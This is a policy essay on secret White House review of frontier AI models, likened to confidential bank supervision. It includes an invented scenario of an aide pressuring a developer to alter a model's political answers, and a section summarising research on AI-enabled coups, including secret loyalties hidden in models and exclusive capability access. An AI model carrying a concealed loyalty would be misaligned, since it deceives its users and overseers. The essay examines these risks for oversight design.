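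On June 26 OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of partners and said openly that the government had asked it to. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, concludes that the program is voluntary "in name only". Critics of regulation agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it an involuntary preapproval regime, and in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute complained of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

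OpenAI's statement is good evidence that a request from officials changed a release, but weaker evidence that the company acted out of fear, since OpenAI may have shared the government's worry about hacking.

The administration finished the detailed framework by August 1 and told a handful of companies that it would not publish the document. Neither the government nor the companies have to release results or even say who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. More than 25 groups from left and right asked for publication, and Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of its preview. The dispute continued in October, according to Gold (2026) in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*. The framework was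 still secret on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers.

### The testing center, the accord and the task forces

Since 2024, a small center in the Commerce Department has tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, also by agreement. The agreements did not provide for public transparency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The center published some assessments, but De Mooy writes that days after the June order, the administration reportedly told it to stop. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center had since been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. The center has no permanent head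 and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The British institute also relies on voluntary access and cannot block a release.

On September 29, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. The text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). At a meeting with officials on December 3, the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the month and aim for a first board review by January 31, 2027 (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

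On October 4, five days after signing the accord, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" that reports to the president and his chief of staff. Clayton is a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission and has cited how financial regulators worked with industry on risk models, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. The announcement gave the Force no stated authority, but its members have considerable authority of their own. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026) lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, and Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic.

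The Justice Department has its own task force, which deals with Clayton's group. The task force can ask prosecutors to notify it when they seek to open an AI case and before they bring charges or settle, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Departments often coordinate cases for good reasons. But together, the officials in these two groups could affect a developer's contracts, investigations and prosecutions, whereas an FDIC supervisor who disliked a bank's customer could not also threaten the bank's defense contracts.

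### Europe, the states and the companies' own evaluators

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test models, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Officials must keep trade secrets and source code confidential. A developer does not need the Commission's approval to release a model, and it can challenge a formal decision in the EU's courts.

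California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to send the state's emergency services office reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The state's public records law does not cover these reports. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. It puts the new oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which Maria Vullo ran when she wrote to banks and insurers about the NRA. Illinois relies on outside audits.

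Anthropic and OpenAI also promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators will not be officials and will have no power over releases, though they may see more than any official does.

### Five conditions from banking

Confidential pressure on banks worked because the standard was vague, the channel was secret, examiners had leverage over approvals, both sides expected to keep dealing with each other, and customers could not effectively sue. The FDIC's crypto pause letters met all five conditions. The table applies the same conditions to AI oversight and extends leverage to include government contracts.

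| Arrangement | Vague standard | Secret channel | Leverage | Repeated dealings | Outsiders cannot sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House review | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| September accord | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| US and UK testing agreements | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| European Commission | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| California and New York reports | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
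| Embedded evaluators | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Leverage matters more than the rest, so counting the answers would be misleading. A California official who receives a secret incident report has little leverage to get a favor from the developer, because he cannot delay a model's release and the fines are small for companies this large. The Commerce Department's testers also have little leverage, unless someone at the White House makes a release depend on their results.

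The European Commission has leverage, and an official there could hint at an investigation as an American official could. But the Commission has to give reasons for a formal decision, and a court can review them. The White House review is closest to the banking cases because officials can affect a release without making a decision that anyone could challenge.

### An invented phone call

Suppose a developer submits a new model for review. On day 25 of the review, a White House aide calls the developer's head of government relations. He tells her that the tests have gone well and that he hopes nothing will hold up the launch. Without asking for anything, he then mentions that his colleagues have noticed how the model describes the president's tax bill.

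She tells the chief executive, who asks a few engineers to make the model's answers on tax "more balanced". The engineers don't know about the call. The NSA's testers examine how well the model hacks computers, not how it answers questions about tax. The company's auditor checks whether the model stays within its safety controls, which a blander answer about a tax bill doesn't violate. Researchers who asked the model the same questions every week might notice the change and when it happened, but they couldn't tell it from an ordinary update. Only the aide and two people at the company know that the launch and the new answers are connected.

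Now suppose the aide wants a different favor. He suggests that a consulting firm for the president's party would make a good trusted partner and that a rival firm could wait. The Center for American Progress imagines a similar case, in which the Republican National Committee gets early access before an election and the Democratic National Committee does not. According to De Mooy, roughly 100 organizations have early access, and nobody has published the criteria for choosing them. The rival firm would know only that it had not been invited, and outsiders would not see the decision.

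The aide could also complain about an existing customer, perhaps a charity that uses the model to help immigrants fill in forms. The developer closes the charity's account and cites its usage policy. Like the fireworks dealer with his bank's letter, the charity then has something in writing to show a reporter but does not know about the call.

The developer could make the call public, which would be illegal for a bank in the same position. OpenAI disclosed the government's request about GPT-5.6 on the day it complied. But the order provides for nondisclosure terms, and as long as the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether those terms bind the developer as well as the government. If the aide spoke in a classified briefing, repeating his words could be a crime. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that most staff at AI companies have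 no security clearance, so few colleagues could check what the company had agreed to.

The developer may not want to complain. Just Security argues that leading companies could welcome such a system because it makes them the government's partners and keeps smaller competitors out. A bank that dropped a payday lender lost some fees, but a developer that did the aide a favor might gain an early launch and an advantage over its rivals. Neither side would then have a reason to disclose the favor.

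No public evidence shows that an official has made such a trade. The Center for American Progress finds it "easy to imagine" secret demands about content, but accepts that the restrictions on Mythos may have been legitimate. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, goes further and warns that a regulatory choke point "will inevitably become a tool of political power". "Inevitably" is too strong, because two IRS commissioners refused to use audits against Nixon's enemies, and most bankers in the FDIC audit reported no pressure over the merchants on its list. But in the same history, officials sometimes did use such a power, and outsiders learned of it years later.

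### From a favor to a concentration of power

Some researchers worry about much larger abuses than an AI model giving a softer answer about taxes. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group seize power even in an established democracy. Would-be rulers have always needed soldiers and civil servants, who could refuse their orders. AI systems that can do the same work would remove that obstacle.

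They describe three dangers. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a model, so that it appears to serve everyone but advances the interests of one person or group. Or a few people could get exclusive access to capabilities, such as planning or hacking, that nobody else can match.

The consulting firm's early access is a small version of the third danger. It is also the favor that leaves the fewest traces, so the abuse outsiders are least likely to notice could have the worst consequences. The advantage would be modest if a rival got the same model a month later. It would be much greater if models were improving quickly and the trusted partners got them a year before rivals, which the order does not rule out.

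An official would find it harder to get a secret loyalty built into a model than to get its political answers changed. An engineer who agrees to soften an answer may well refuse to hide a loyalty to the president, and more people would have to keep the secret. Davidson and his colleagues also write about systems more capable than those they had seen, so they are warning about what could happen rather than reporting what has happened. Still, a developer that changes a model for an official without telling its users has already accepted the kind of concealment that a secret loyalty requires.

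Their argument also supports closer oversight, because a company's leaders could build a secret loyalty into a model or keep the best model for themselves. The clearest deliberate change to a model's politics so far came from its owner, xAI, which rewrote Grok's instructions. If nobody outside a company is allowed to inspect its models, the public has to trust a few unelected executives.

### Why some of the oversight should stay confidential

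A published report that a model can break into a certain kind of power plant would tell attackers where to start. Published details of how testers got dangerous biological advice out of a model would help others do the same. Developers also have to protect their weights, since a thief who copied them could run the model without its safeguards. Developers, like bankers, would be less candid with inspectors if the inspectors' reports were public. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* adds that early warning of offensive hacking abilities has strategic value to the government, which would want to keep such warnings private.

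AI developers are also better able to resist than most banks, because they are few and rich and reporters follow them closely. Anthropic publicly rejected the Pentagon's terms and sued when the government punished it, which a bank with $500 million in assets would hardly dare to do. But having so few developers also helps officials. The Center for American Progress counts three American companies with a clear lead, so an aide would need to call only those three to try to change the answers most people get from the best models.

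These are good reasons to hide test methods, weaknesses and weights, but not the rules themselves. De Mooy points out that export controls have worked this way for decades. The government published the encryption strengths and computing speeds that made a product subject to export controls, but kept its assessment methods classified.

### Safeguards that would transfer, and their costs

The easiest step would be to publish which capabilities bring a model under review. A developer could then predict whether its model was covered, and an official could not invent a reason afterwards. The drawback is that a developer could keep its model just below the threshold, and foreign governments would learn which capabilities worry the NSA. A threshold based on the computing power used in training is easier to measure, but De Mooy warns that developers can improve a model after training without crossing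 it, so officials would have to keep revising any published threshold.

A deadline would spare AI developers the wait for an answer that wore down banks during the crypto pauses. De Mooy proposes that a developer be free to release its model when the review period ends, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and states its grounds. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court similarly required film censors to decide quickly and to go to court themselves if they wanted to ban a film, though whether a model's answers count as protected speech is still unsettled. But a deadline could also allow a harmful model to be released because testers ran out of time. That is a real possibility with a testing center on $10 million a year, so a deadline would have to come with more money for testing.

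Written reasons and a right to appeal would help a developer that wants to challenge a restriction. The Center for American Progress asks that courts be able to review any restriction and that Congress be able to override it. Judges would need to see classified evidence, and a lawsuit could easily last longer than the 30-day review. A right to appeal would not prevent favors that suit both the developer and the government, because neither would have a reason to challenge them.

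Dealing with those favors requires someone outside the arrangement to see them. One way is to publish the list of trusted partners and the date each got access, after a delay of perhaps six months. Publishing it immediately would show hackers which hospitals and utilities held powerful tools, and a delay reduces that risk without removing it. With a much longer delay, an election could pass before the public learned that one political party's consultants had the model first.

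Officials and developers could also log every contact about a model's political answers, its customers or its partners, while engineers remained free to discuss security flaws without a record. This would take little effort, but an official and a developer who both want to hide a favor will leave it out, so the log depends on employees who are willing to report what is missing. SB 53 protects staff who report catastrophic risks, which would not include a favor involving a model's answer about taxes. Protecting more kinds of reports would lead to some false complaints and leaked trade secrets.

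Another safeguard is to keep the testers away from officials who have something to bargain with. The James Madison Institute cites a proposal under which developers would share new models with the Commerce Department's center a few weeks before release, without waiting for approval. The administration has instead brought the center closer to the White House. Supporters told the Associated Press that the move could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. An independent center might also be slower to warn the president about a dangerous model. But if the testers report to an aide who also has opinions about how models answer tax questions, a developer cannot know whether the testers' concerns or the aide's opinions are delaying its launch.

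The embedded evaluators could look for evidence that none of these records would contain. If their contracts allowed it, they could compare a model's training instructions with what the company has published, and ask why an answer changed in the week of a launch. Searching for a secret loyalty is harder, because nobody has a reliable test for behavior that a model shows only in rare circumstances. The evaluators would also need access to the company's most valuable secrets, and each additional person with that access is another person a rival or foreign government could bribe.
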